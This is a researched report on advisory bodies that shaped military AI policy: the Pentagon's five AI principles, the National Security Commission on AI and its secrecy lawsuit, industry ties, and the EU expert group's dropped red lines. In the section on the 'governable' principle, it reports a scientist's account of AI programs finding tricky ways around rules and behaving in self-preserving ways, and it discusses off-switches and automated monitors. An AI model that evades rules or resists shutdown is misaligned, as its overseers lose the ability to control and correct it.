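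The board met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Its agenda allowed half an hour for the principles, five of the 12 members joined by phone, and technical problems made discussion difficult, but all voted in favour. Members of the public could speak for two minutes each, but only after the vote, and board members were not allowed to answer. The public therefore had its main chance to influence the text earlier, through hearings and written comments.

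### The five principles

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper approved the principles, and the Pentagon announced them on 24 February 2020. They apply to all the Pentagon's uses of AI, including weapons, maintenance and office software. The table compares the main text of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* with the version in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

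| Principle | In plain words | A notable edit by the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and answer for what AI does | "Human beings" became "DoD personnel", and the word "outcomes" went |
| Equitable | The Pentagon takes steps against unintended bias | "Avoid" became "minimize", and the reference to harming people went |
| Traceable | People understand how a system works and can check its data, methods and documents | "Technical experts" became "relevant personnel" |
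| Reliable | Each system has a defined use, and the Pentagon tests it for that use throughout its life | "Robustness" became "effectiveness" |
| Governable | The Pentagon can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off | "Human or automated" went |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said lawyers had made most of the changes to suit the department while keeping the board's "spirit and intent". He also said the traceability principle now covered more people, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020).

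The edit to the first principle matters more for vendors. In the board's wording, "human beings" remain responsible for a system's development and outcomes, while the Pentagon's wording assigns responsibility only to its own personnel. If a contractor's engineer mislabeled thousands of training images and a drone later struck a school bus, the engineer would be among those responsible under the board's wording but not under the Pentagon's. The edit doesn't change anyone's legal liability, but the adopted text places less responsibility on companies than the board's text did.

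In the second principle, "bias" has its statistical meaning. Roff told WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) that the Pentagon may want a system biased towards certain patterns, such as signs of enemy vehicles. The principle addresses unintended bias, such as when software that helps set pay starts favouring one group without anyone noticing.

### Who may press the off switch

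The fifth principle changed twice, first at the October meeting and then at the Pentagon. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) printed the wording the board had on the morning of the meeting.

| | Draft before the meeting | Text the board approved | Text the Pentagon adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
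| How to stop a system | "disengage or deactivate" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| When to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Danny Hillis, a computer scientist and co-founder of the technology company Applied Invention, asked for the first change. He told the meeting that AI programs he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules", and that some of their behaviour was in effect self-preserving. Medin, of Google, said afterwards that the draft already allowed a person to shut a system down, but that Hillis "felt very strongly" about including the word "human". Medin stressed automatic cut-offs, such as a simple program or piece of hardware that monitors the AI and blocks certain actions.

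The compromise did not guarantee human control. A drone searching for enemy radar might lose contact with its operator and start circling over a hospital. If a built-in monitor makes it land, the design satisfies both the board's wording and the Pentagon's, even though no person could have intervened. The lawyers' edit therefore changed little about what the principle strictly required, but it removed a word that an official reviewing a new weapon could have cited when asking for a manual override.

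In a footnote to the supporting document, the board says it was "worth discussing" whether AI systems should be built so that people can disable them completely. It decided against requiring this because the military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can call back after a certain point, and a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department". This is the clearest case in the published record of the board choosing a weaker rule, and its stated reason was the military's freedom of action, not the cost to suppliers.

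There is no public evidence that a company asked for the Pentagon's edit. Shanahan's remark about lawyers applied to most of the changes, and he did not single out this one.

### Did the companies capture the text?

The principles bind the Pentagon but impose no direct duty on vendors and carry no penalty. The board wrote that it did not intend them to "restrict the Department's capabilities". They affect vendors only through procurement, for example if an officer refuses to buy a system because its developer won't explain where the training data came from.

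Vendors had something to gain from the principles. For years much of Silicon Valley had regarded military work as "anathema", a word Army Technology quotes from the Wall Street Journal. A published code of ethics gives executives an answer to employees who object to a Pentagon contract. Officials also saw the principles as a way to work more with companies outside the traditional defence industry, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence*.

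Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare and had taken part in the board's expert sessions, told the Associated Press that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war*, which quotes her, criticized the Pentagon for promising to minimize bias without explaining how, and for offering nothing specific on autonomous weapons despite growing calls for a ban.

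Supporters replied that the principles required practical work from the Pentagon. To follow them, it has to define each system's purpose, test it for that use throughout its life, and keep auditable records. The supporting document describes what this could involve, including data sheets that record how developers collected and cleaned their data, and logs of who used a system and why. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), from a Washington defence think tank, called the principles a milestone worth celebrating but said the harder job of implementing them was just beginning.

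Both sides have a point, because the same principle can require a lot or almost nothing depending on who enforces it. The traceability principle would be harder to meet for a company that treats its training data as a trade secret than for Google, Microsoft and IBM, which had started pilot projects on documenting such data by 2019. This would give the three companies a small advantage of the kind George Stigler described, though there is no sign that anyone wrote the principle to create it.

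The case for regulatory capture is weak, mainly because the Pentagon would probably have adopted similar principles anyway. Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the first principle repeats most of that phrase. The board took the label "traceable" from principles that the United States had approved at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in May 2019. Campaigners did not get the ban on autonomous weapons they wanted, but the Pentagon had not been considering one before the board started. In public, at least, the executives did not argue for looser rules. Schmidt said that giving up human control and responsibility would cross a line "that should not be crossed".

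The board also urged the Pentagon to move to large-scale cloud computing, which the Pentagon later did, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing, so this recommendation had a more obvious commercial value than the ethics principles and is a better place to look for industry capture of the board.

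### What became of the principles

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center took charge of putting the principles into practice. Shanahan hired an ethicist and promised guidance on procurement, technical safeguards and training. Roff told WBUR that officials had begun to use "responsible AI" as shorthand for a system that met the principles. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, required AI in these weapons to be consistent with the principles. Advice from a board that included technology executives thus became a requirement in Pentagon policy.

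The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which required "any lawful use" clauses in contracts, does not mention the principles. This omission does not repeal them, and the 2023 directive still referred to them when President Trump ordered its revision in June. Defense One took the omission as a sign that the Pentagon was playing down the ethical use of AI, "if not abandoning" it. Whether the new directive still refers to the principles will be better evidence of their standing than their omission from the strategy.

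In March 2026, Roff wasn't sure what the omission meant. She thought the word "equitable" might have become politically toxic, although it had never meant what its critics assumed. People inside the Pentagon were still discussing responsible AI, she said, but they were under pressure to field prototypes faster.

A former senior defence official who worked on military AI told Defense One that high testing standards matter more than the policies around them, which the official called "window dressing". On that view, the armed services can follow the "reliable" principle without naming it, provided they keep testing. The Pentagon had already cut the office that oversees their testing by about half in May 2025. The official thought the services would test carefully anyway, because their own members would be at risk.

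### The boards of 2026

Schmidt stepped down as chair in September 2020, and Mark Sirangelo, a former executive of the aerospace company Sierra Nevada, succeeded him (Doubleday, 2020, *Former Google chief Schmidt departs as head of Pentagon’s Defense Innovation Board*). By then Schmidt was also leading a commission on AI that Congress had created.

On 29 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth approved a merger of the board with the older Defense Science Board. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Department of War blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delays. The new Science, Technology and Innovation Board had 33 members after a second round of appointments. The department published their names and titles but not their employers, so readers have to research each member to learn who has a stake in AI. Eight are retired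 military officers, and another member, Christopher Miller, was acting Secretary of Defense at the end of Trump's first term. Defense One reported that the members also include private-sector specialists in neural networks.

The Defense Innovation Board debated and voted in public, while the Defense Science Board usually met in private. The new board is still subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but it closed a three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, in May 2026. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) explains that classified material would run through the whole discussion. The meeting was about a missile test range in the Pacific, so the secrecy was unsurprising, and it does not show that the board would also discuss AI policy in private. The board's other early assignment was to speed up and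 secure the Pentagon's software.

Investors have a more visible place on another panel. The Defense Policy Board advises Hegseth and the Under Secretary for Policy on strategy, and Hegseth replaced its members in 2026. Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry* counted 15 appointees and found that at least eight had close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments. (The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* counted 13 names.) Three have backgrounds in technology companies or the funds that invest in them:

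- Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in Anduril, Shield AI, Skydio and Saronic. All four have Pentagon contracts, and Anduril alone signed an agreement with the Army in March 2026 worth up to $20 billion.
- Theo Wold is a senior counsellor at Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military to identify and strike targets in Iran.
- Blake Masters used to work for the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, and now invests in start-ups himself.

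Such ties go back to at least 2003, when the Center for Public Integrity found that nine of the board's 30 members had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defence contracts over two years. The difference now is how closely Andreessen's investments match a policy under revision, Directive 3000.09. The Under Secretary for Policy takes part in both of the directive's senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and Anduril and Shield AI develop autonomous military systems. Andreessen has also argued in print that fear of "killer AI" is not a reason to regulate AI. There is no public evidence that the board has advised on the directive, but its members advise the Under Secretary, who is among the officials with the most say over how strictly the Pentagon applies it.

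Federal law bars these members from working on particular matters that affect their own finances. The rule works well for contract awards, since Andreessen can recuse himself when the subject is Anduril. But it may not cover a broad policy change such as a looser review process, which would help every maker of autonomous weapons. His financial disclosure form is confidential, like those of the earlier board. The Next Web stressed that nothing suggests he has done anything improper. It also gave the argument for appointing him, that the Pentagon spent decades overpaying a few contractors while start-ups moved ahead in drones and AI, and it needs advice from people who understand those companies. The article added that an investor in such start-ups would naturally make the same argument.

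In June 2025 the Army went further and commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab as reserve officers in a new unit, Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. They reportedly did not have to take the Army's fitness test or its six-week course for directly commissioned officers. Army Technology warned that their companies could learn what the military would want to buy and then influence how it buys it, and claimed that no formal mechanism limits this. That claim is overstated, because federal conflict-of-interest law treats reserve officers as special government employees while they are on active duty for training.

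Their commissions could still matter for the rules on autonomous weapons. The working group for reviews under Directive 3000.09 is closed to vendors but open to active-duty service members, so a technology executive called to active duty would formally qualify. There are no reports that the Army has tried this, and an executive would presumably have to withdraw from any review of their employer's product.

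## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who was already chairing the Defense Innovation Board. The commission had a much wider task than the board, which wrote principles for one department. It advised the President and Congress on how the United States should develop AI for national security, from research budgets to autonomous weapons, and gave them draft laws to go with the advice. Four of its 15 members worked for Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google.

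The commission could only make recommendations. Congress gave it $10 million from the Pentagon's budget and told it to deliver three public reports, which could have a classified annex. It was due to close in October 2020, but Congress extended it by a year.

### Who sat on the commission

Legislators chose most of the members, as Judge Trevor McFadden explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first of two rulings in a lawsuit about the commission's secrecy. The chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees appointed 12 commissioners, the Secretary of Defense appointed two, and the Secretary of Commerce appointed one. The table groups the members by their employers in December 2019, as listed by EPIC, the privacy group that brought the lawsuit.

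| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs; Andrew Moore, head of Google Cloud AI |
| Former technology executive | Eric Schmidt (chair), formerly of Google and Alphabet |
| Investors | Chris Darby of In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies; Gilman Louie of Alsop Louie Partners |
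| Universities and research organizations | Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory; Ken Ford of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition; José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University; William Mark of SRI International; Jason Matheny of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Former officials | Robert Work (vice chair), former Deputy Secretary of Defense; Katharina McFarland, a consultant and former Pentagon acquisition chief; Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundation |

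A third of the commissioners had ties to the four cloud providers, counting Schmidt, who was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company in 2019. No commissioner worked for a privacy or arms control group, though Clyburn's foundation funds human rights work.

In 2022 the Pentagon awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to the same four companies. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes the award and the tech industry's growing role in defence policy. The overlap is weak evidence that the commission helped its members' employers. The Pentagon had announced its plan to buy commercial cloud services in 2018, before the commission first met, and few other US companies could have supplied them on that scale.

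### Disclosure and stepping aside

Schmidt and many others at the commission were special government employees, like the members of the Defense Innovation Board. In a letter to Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin, Warren (2022) noted that the Pentagon requires such advisers to disqualify themselves in writing from particular matters that could affect their disclosed interests. An adviser who still participates personally and substantially in such a matter can face up to five years in prison, or a civil penalty of up to $110,107 per violation.

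How these rules worked at the commission is less clear. The Pentagon paid for the commission, but Congress had made it independent. The rule also may not cover broad policy, so a commissioner could plausibly argue that it did not apply to most of the commission's work, such as its proposal to double the national research budget.

Warren asked Austin whether any member of the commission or the board had received an ethics waiver, sold investments or stepped aside from a discussion. No public reply or record of a commissioner's recusal has turned up, though commissioners may have recused themselves without public notice. Warren has proposed a bill that would require agencies to post ethics and recusal information for members of advisory committees.

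According to *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), Schmidt's disclosure form ran to 38 pages, far longer than the other commissioners' forms. The commission withheld the entire form when EPIC asked for the commission's records.

### EPIC's lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Pentagon for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission in September. It wanted drafts, minutes and working papers, along with advance notice of meetings and the right to attend. Neither body produced the records, and EPIC sued on 27 September. By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, all closed to the public.

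The government first argued that the commission was not an "agency" and so was not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. McFadden rejected this on 3 December 2019. The Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words when it created the commission. In the same defence act, Congress had expressly exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, from the Freedom of Information Act, so it could have exempted the AI commission too if it had wanted to.

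The government then argued instead that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee that had to hold open meetings. Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument too on 1 June 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, because it had to look backward by producing old records on request and forward by announcing its meetings and opening them to the public.

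The government's fallback argument was that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees. The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts any group made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden found that the commissioners were temporary and worked only intermittently. Their posts would end with the commission, which met in full every other month, and they all had day jobs. If the government had won this point, an agency could have taken a panel of company executives outside the Act by giving each of them a short federal appointment.

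The June order came nine months before the final report. By then, the commission had held five full meetings in private, and had chosen its subjects and formed its working groups out of public view. It then held a series of public meetings. At the last, held online on 1 March 2021, the members unanimously approved the final report, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). EPIC and the government settled the rest of the case that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

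### What the records showed

Between January 2020 and February 2021 the commission released 14 batches of records. They included emails from Schmidt and from all four of the cloud providers' employees. EPIC's summaries do not describe any email in which a commissioner changed a recommendation to suit an employer. They do give some idea of what the commission was reading and discussing in private:

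- An internal report on China described the "draconian" consequences of its surveillance, but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI.
- An outside presentation endorsed AI tools for screening job applicants and claimed that hiring quickly was as important as making good decisions.
- Staff exchanged emails about a footnote in the interim report that sharply criticized Europe's data protection law. The commission blacked out the names of the people involved.
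- Schmidt corresponded in April 2019 about extending the commission's mandate, according to emails that EPIC (2020) posted. Congress granted the extra year later in 2019.

EPIC chose these examples, and it had campaigned for stricter limits on AI than the commission recommended. A background paper is also weak evidence of what the commissioners believed. The records are evidence that the commission heard a good deal from people who wanted faster adoption of AI, but they are weaker evidence that any company steered it.

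*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* describes another set of emails, which the Tech Transparency Project obtained through its own records request. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private venture, asked the commission's staff to suggest people he could meet "in a personal capacity" on a trip to China. A research director at the commission replied that they would be "happy to help out". The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including a one-page note on interesting companies in Beijing. Federal ethics rules bar officials like Schmidt from using a subordinate's working time for private purposes. It is fair to ask whether he broke those rules, but the emails do not prove that he did. The released emails include no recommendations from the staff, and the names of the people who received the tasks are blacked out.

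### What the final report recommended

The final report had 16 chapters and based much of its argument on competition with China. "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans," the commissioners wrote, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021). Several of the recommendations could have benefited companies that some commissioners worked for. The first two columns below draw mainly on NSCAI's *The Final Report* and on Warren's letter. The third is an inference about commercial interests.

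| Subject | Recommendation | Possible benefit to members' employers |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Raise federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Grants, contracts and a larger supply of trained researchers |
| Research computing | Build a national AI research infrastructure that gives more people access to computing and data | Sales of cloud computing, unless the government built its own |
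| Pentagon adoption | Put the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025 | Sales of cloud services and AI software |
| Microchips | Stay at least two generations ahead of rivals and revive US manufacturing | A more secure supply of chips for data centres |
| China | Create a White House body to plan for technological competition | Government support against Chinese rivals |

In a later statement to the Senate, Schmidt said that the $32 billion was for research outside defence and would match Cold War levels of spending as a share of the economy. It was nearly 19 times the Biden administration's request for civilian AI research in 2022, which was $1.7 billion according to Winters. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners called even their larger figure of $40 billion a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions in federal spending eventually.

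More public money for AI would clearly benefit companies that sell AI. The benefit to them from the research infrastructure is less clear. If the government rented the computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all four would gain customers. But cheap access for universities and start-ups could also produce competitors, and George Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that established firms would resist that.

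The report also proposed safeguards: risk assessments of government AI systems, an independent auditor, a stronger role for the federal privacy board, and a task force to recommend legal limits on the use of AI. EPIC had urged the commission to propose binding limits itself and accused it of wanting to "kick the can down the road". The safeguards would mostly have applied to government agencies. Companies selling to them would have had some extra paperwork, but the commission did not ask Congress to ban any use of AI that a vendor might want to sell.

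### Autonomous weapons

In the chapter NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission reached four conclusions:

1. Militaries can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorizes their use and the weapons are properly designed and tested.
2. The Pentagon's existing procedures are good enough to ensure this for US weapons.
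3. There is little evidence that rivals such as Russia and China have equally rigorous procedures.
4. The United States should not support a global ban.

On the first point, the commission held that a person must be accountable for an attack but need not approve every step of it. Once a commander has authorized an attack on a group of targets, the weapon can complete the later steps alone. How often a person should step in depends on the setting. A weapon operating for a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need new authorization more often than one underwater. The commission warned that requiring approval for every step might lead commanders to use unguided weapons that kill more civilians.

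The commission gave three reasons for opposing a ban on autonomous weapons. First, countries had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, so a treaty might be too vague or might prohibit weapons the United States already used. Second, nobody could verify compliance. A drone with a human operator can look identical to one without, and inspectors would need access to its code at short notice, which no military is likely to allow. Third, the commission expected Russia and China to break their promises. A treaty would then restrain mainly the countries that obey international law, and might divide the United States from allies that signed it.

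The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this position with the view of campaigners who doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to obey the laws of war. The lack of a definition, one of the commission's reasons, is as much a reason to negotiate one as to give up on a treaty. The verification problem is more serious, but the commission did not always treat it as decisive. In the same chapter, it urged the United States to seek pledges from Russia and China that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify these pledges but argued that they could still make a crisis less dangerous.

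The commission could answer that the United States would give up nothing by making the nuclear pledge, which only restated existing US policy, but would give up useful weapons under a ban on autonomous ones. That reply is reasonable, but it means the real disagreement is over the weapons' military value. The commission also left room for narrower agreements on specific technologies if verification became possible, and recommended research into verification methods.

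There is little evidence that company members changed this part of the report. The United States already opposed a ban, and the commissioners said they supported the existing policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act of June 2026 would make a principle similar to the report's nuclear recommendation law.

### From report to law

Along with its recommendations, NSCAI provided draft executive orders and draft legislative text. The legislative text made the commission's advice unusually easy for Congress to adopt, because a congressional aide with little time and no background in AI could start from the commission's wording instead of writing new text.

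Toh and Ayoub write that Congress put more than 100 of the recommendations into law in 2021. The commission claimed more loosely on Twitter that September that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills", only some of which had become law. Neither number is a good measure of importance, because an order to write a report counts the same as a billion-dollar programme.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, now in the U.S. Code (2024), became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so that report can't have caused it. The commission's earlier reports may have contributed.

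The commission's influence on spending is harder to trace than its influence on wording. In 2021 it called for much more spending on AI. In July 2022, as Warren noted, the Senate's version of the fiscal 2023 defence authorization act included an extra $75 million specifically for carrying out the commission's recommendations. This links the report directly to a bill, but it doesn't show that any money was paid, because the Senate's text was not final and an authorization act only permits spending. Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations act.

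Microchips involved far larger sums. The commission had urged the government to revive domestic manufacturing, and in 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act to subsidize it. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, Schmidt and his proxies played a major part in shaping the law, which could benefit companies in his network of investments. The group based this on White House meeting records, lobbying disclosures and other public documents. But crediting the whole law to the commission would overstate its role, since Schmidt exerted much of his influence through his own organizations and contacts, and chip makers had obvious reasons to lobby for the subsidies themselves.

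Schmidt has claimed greater influence for the commission. Warren quotes him as saying it helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion", and that a similar team had comparable success with "the secret stuff". If he was right about the secret work, the public can't assess part of the commission's influence.

### Schmidt's investments

Warren's letter drew on reporting by CNBC and Protocol, a technology news site. Schmidt and his business partners had invested more than $2 billion in companies focused on AI, and some of these companies won federal contracts while he chaired the commission or the Defense Innovation Board. The best-known is Rebellion Defense, which makes AI software for the military. The Air Force selected it to compete for work worth up to $950 million, but that ceiling is a poor guide to what the company earned. Another, Duality Technologies, won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's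 research agency, while Schmidt still chaired the commission. He also invested personally in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He had disclosed that investment to the government, but the public learned of its connection to his official role only later.

Other contracts in this debate are easy to link to the wrong company or advisory body. Google won a $17 million subcontract for image recognition, but Warren cites it in connection with Schmidt's work on the Defense Innovation Board, before the commission existed. The Army's contract for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $22 billion, went to Microsoft. It produced no effective prototype, and the Army later reassigned it to Anduril. Any conflict of interest that contract created on the commission would have been Horvitz's, not Schmidt's.

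In 2019, while Schmidt was warning about Chinese AI, his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds into Hillhouse Capital, an investor in many Chinese AI companies. The commission's final report later named Hillhouse as an example of the competition facing the West. The Tech Transparency Project treats the investment as hypocrisy. But the investment counts against a financial motive for his warnings, since someone with money in Chinese AI would lose from a harsh US policy towards it.

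### The defence of the commission

In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schmidt described the commission as a bipartisan body that Congress had set up and whose report was public. His defenders can add that legislators from both parties picked most of the members, presumably because they wanted people who had built AI systems. Jassy's and Catz's employers were publicly known. The commissioners had no power to spend public money, and elected officials could ignore their recommendations, as they largely did with the proposed $32 billion.

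Most of this is true, and it makes the commission more legitimate than a private meeting between officials and vendors. Ten members also had no job at, or known advisory role with, the four cloud providers, and they voted for the same report. But although Congress had the right to choose the members, they could still have had an interest in the result. Publishing the report helped critics attack its conclusions, but did not show them which options the commission had dropped during its closed first year. Information capture is also a risk, because elected officials decide less freely when they depend on a commission for the facts, the spending targets and the draft bills.

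The conflict of interest was real, but there is no direct evidence that it changed a recommendation. Concern about China was already widespread, and the White House had launched its own AI initiative by February 2019, before the commission's first full meeting. A commission of academics and retired officials might well have asked for more research money too. It is harder to guess whether it would have asked for as much or been more willing to propose binding limits on the technology.

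After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from his family's fund. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, and continued to focus on competition with China. It can send Congress the same kind of advice, but as a private think tank it has no duty to open its meetings or release its emails, so EPIC could not bring a similar lawsuit against it.

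## European and United Nations forums on military AI

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked them to write ethics guidelines. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later said that industry members had his "red lines" removed, including one on autonomous weapons. In 2024 the UN's disarmament research institute set up a roundtable on military AI with Microsoft as a partner. Both bodies produce guidelines and material for diplomats, and neither buys AI for an army. Companies that take part therefore aren't negotiating with a customer, and what they agree to becomes a contract term only if a government later puts it in a contract.

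### Who wrote the European guidelines

According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Trade associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. Four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from consumer and civil rights organizations. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had an employee in the group. Airbus, which builds military aircraft as well as airliners, had the most obvious interest in what the group wrote about weapons.

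The Commission had a practical reason for inviting companies, since they would have to apply the guidelines, which would be voluntary. Smuha (2019) makes this point in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She coordinated the group for the Commission but wrote the article in her own name.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining red lines, meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and settled on several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger said industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" deleted from the whole document.

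A second member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, backed him up, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, declined to comment. Industry was not entirely on one side, however, because Bergmann, who helped draft the red lines, also worked for a company.

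### Three versions of the text

The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a blog post by a law firm that took part in the group's workshops, describes an earlier leaked draft with a list of red lines. By December, the term "red lines" was gone from the relevant heading. The table compares the leaked draft with AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) and the final version.

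| | Leaked draft | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Red Lines for the application of AI" | "Critical concerns raised by AI" | Critical concerns |
| Status of the listed uses | They "should not happen on EU-territory" | Members disagree about how far they raise concerns | Examples that need careful consideration |
| Autonomous weapons | A red line, by Metzinger's account | A concern, with support for the European Parliament's resolution | A concern, with support for the same resolution |
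| Long-term risks, such as AI that improves itself | Not known | A short subsection, marked as highly controversial | A footnote |

The weapons passage changed most before the public saw an official draft, when it went from a prohibition to a concern. Between the two official versions, it mainly moved from the chapter on ethical purpose to a closing section, beside examples of beneficial AI. More than 500 people commented on the December text, and most of them were responding to a list that had already been weakened.

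The December paragraph on weapons reads as if the group was divided. The group wrote that human beings "are, and must remain, responsible and accountable for all casualties" and warned of an uncontrollable arms race, but added that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage, for example by sparing children. It ended by supporting the resolution the European Parliament passed on 12 September 2018.

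That resolution called for international negotiations on a binding treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and passed by 566 votes to 47, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call*. The December draft described it as a call for a common legal position on human control and didn't mention a prohibition. But the final text backed the Parliament's position, including a treaty to ban the weapons, as Petitjean reported in April 2019 in *“Prudent” guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*.

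The group continued to support a ban on autonomous weapons after dropping the red line against them. A treaty would depend on governments that had been arguing for years, and companies could keep working on the weapons until those governments agreed. A red line against research would have meant that European companies should stop at once, although nobody had the power to enforce the guidelines.

### Replies to Metzinger

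Smuha's main reply is that the group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no set of members could impose its views on the others. Any member, including Metzinger, could also have refused to sign and published a dissent, but none did. But consensus favors members who want to remove a prohibition over those who want to keep it. Industry members could not force their own wording on the group, but they could refuse to accept a red line, which left Metzinger to either accept the weaker text or hold up the whole document. A vote would hardly have helped him, since industry held half the seats.

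Smuha also says that opinions on the most disputed points often did not divide by employer. Klöver and Fanta's reporting confirms this for long-term risks, since two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if the section on them stayed in. However, Smuha's examples are long-term risks and a principle of doing good, and she does not discuss how the red lines were dropped.

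The final guidelines state that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that nobody may balance them against other aims, so Metzinger went too far when he said the document had no non-negotiable principles left. Where no acceptable trade-off exists, the group wrote, development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". The red lines were meant to name specific products or uses, but this passage names none, so a maker of targeting software could conclude either that it must stop or that its product was acceptable.

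Metzinger also made the broader charge that industry cultivates ethical debate to delay legislation. Häggström (2019) quotes him on this and agrees in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Häggström is not a neutral witness, because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt. The guidelines did cause some delay, since the group was also supposed to advise on laws and suspended that discussion in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time. Yet in June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines came out, the same 52 members called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns", so any attempt to keep these uses off the legislative agenda through softer wording soon failed.

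The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the guidelines as practical. Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject. A year later, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had ignored its experts when it wrote its policy paper on AI, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

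### What the group could have changed

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers several subjects on Metzinger's list. It bans some kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It does not regulate autonomous weapons, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

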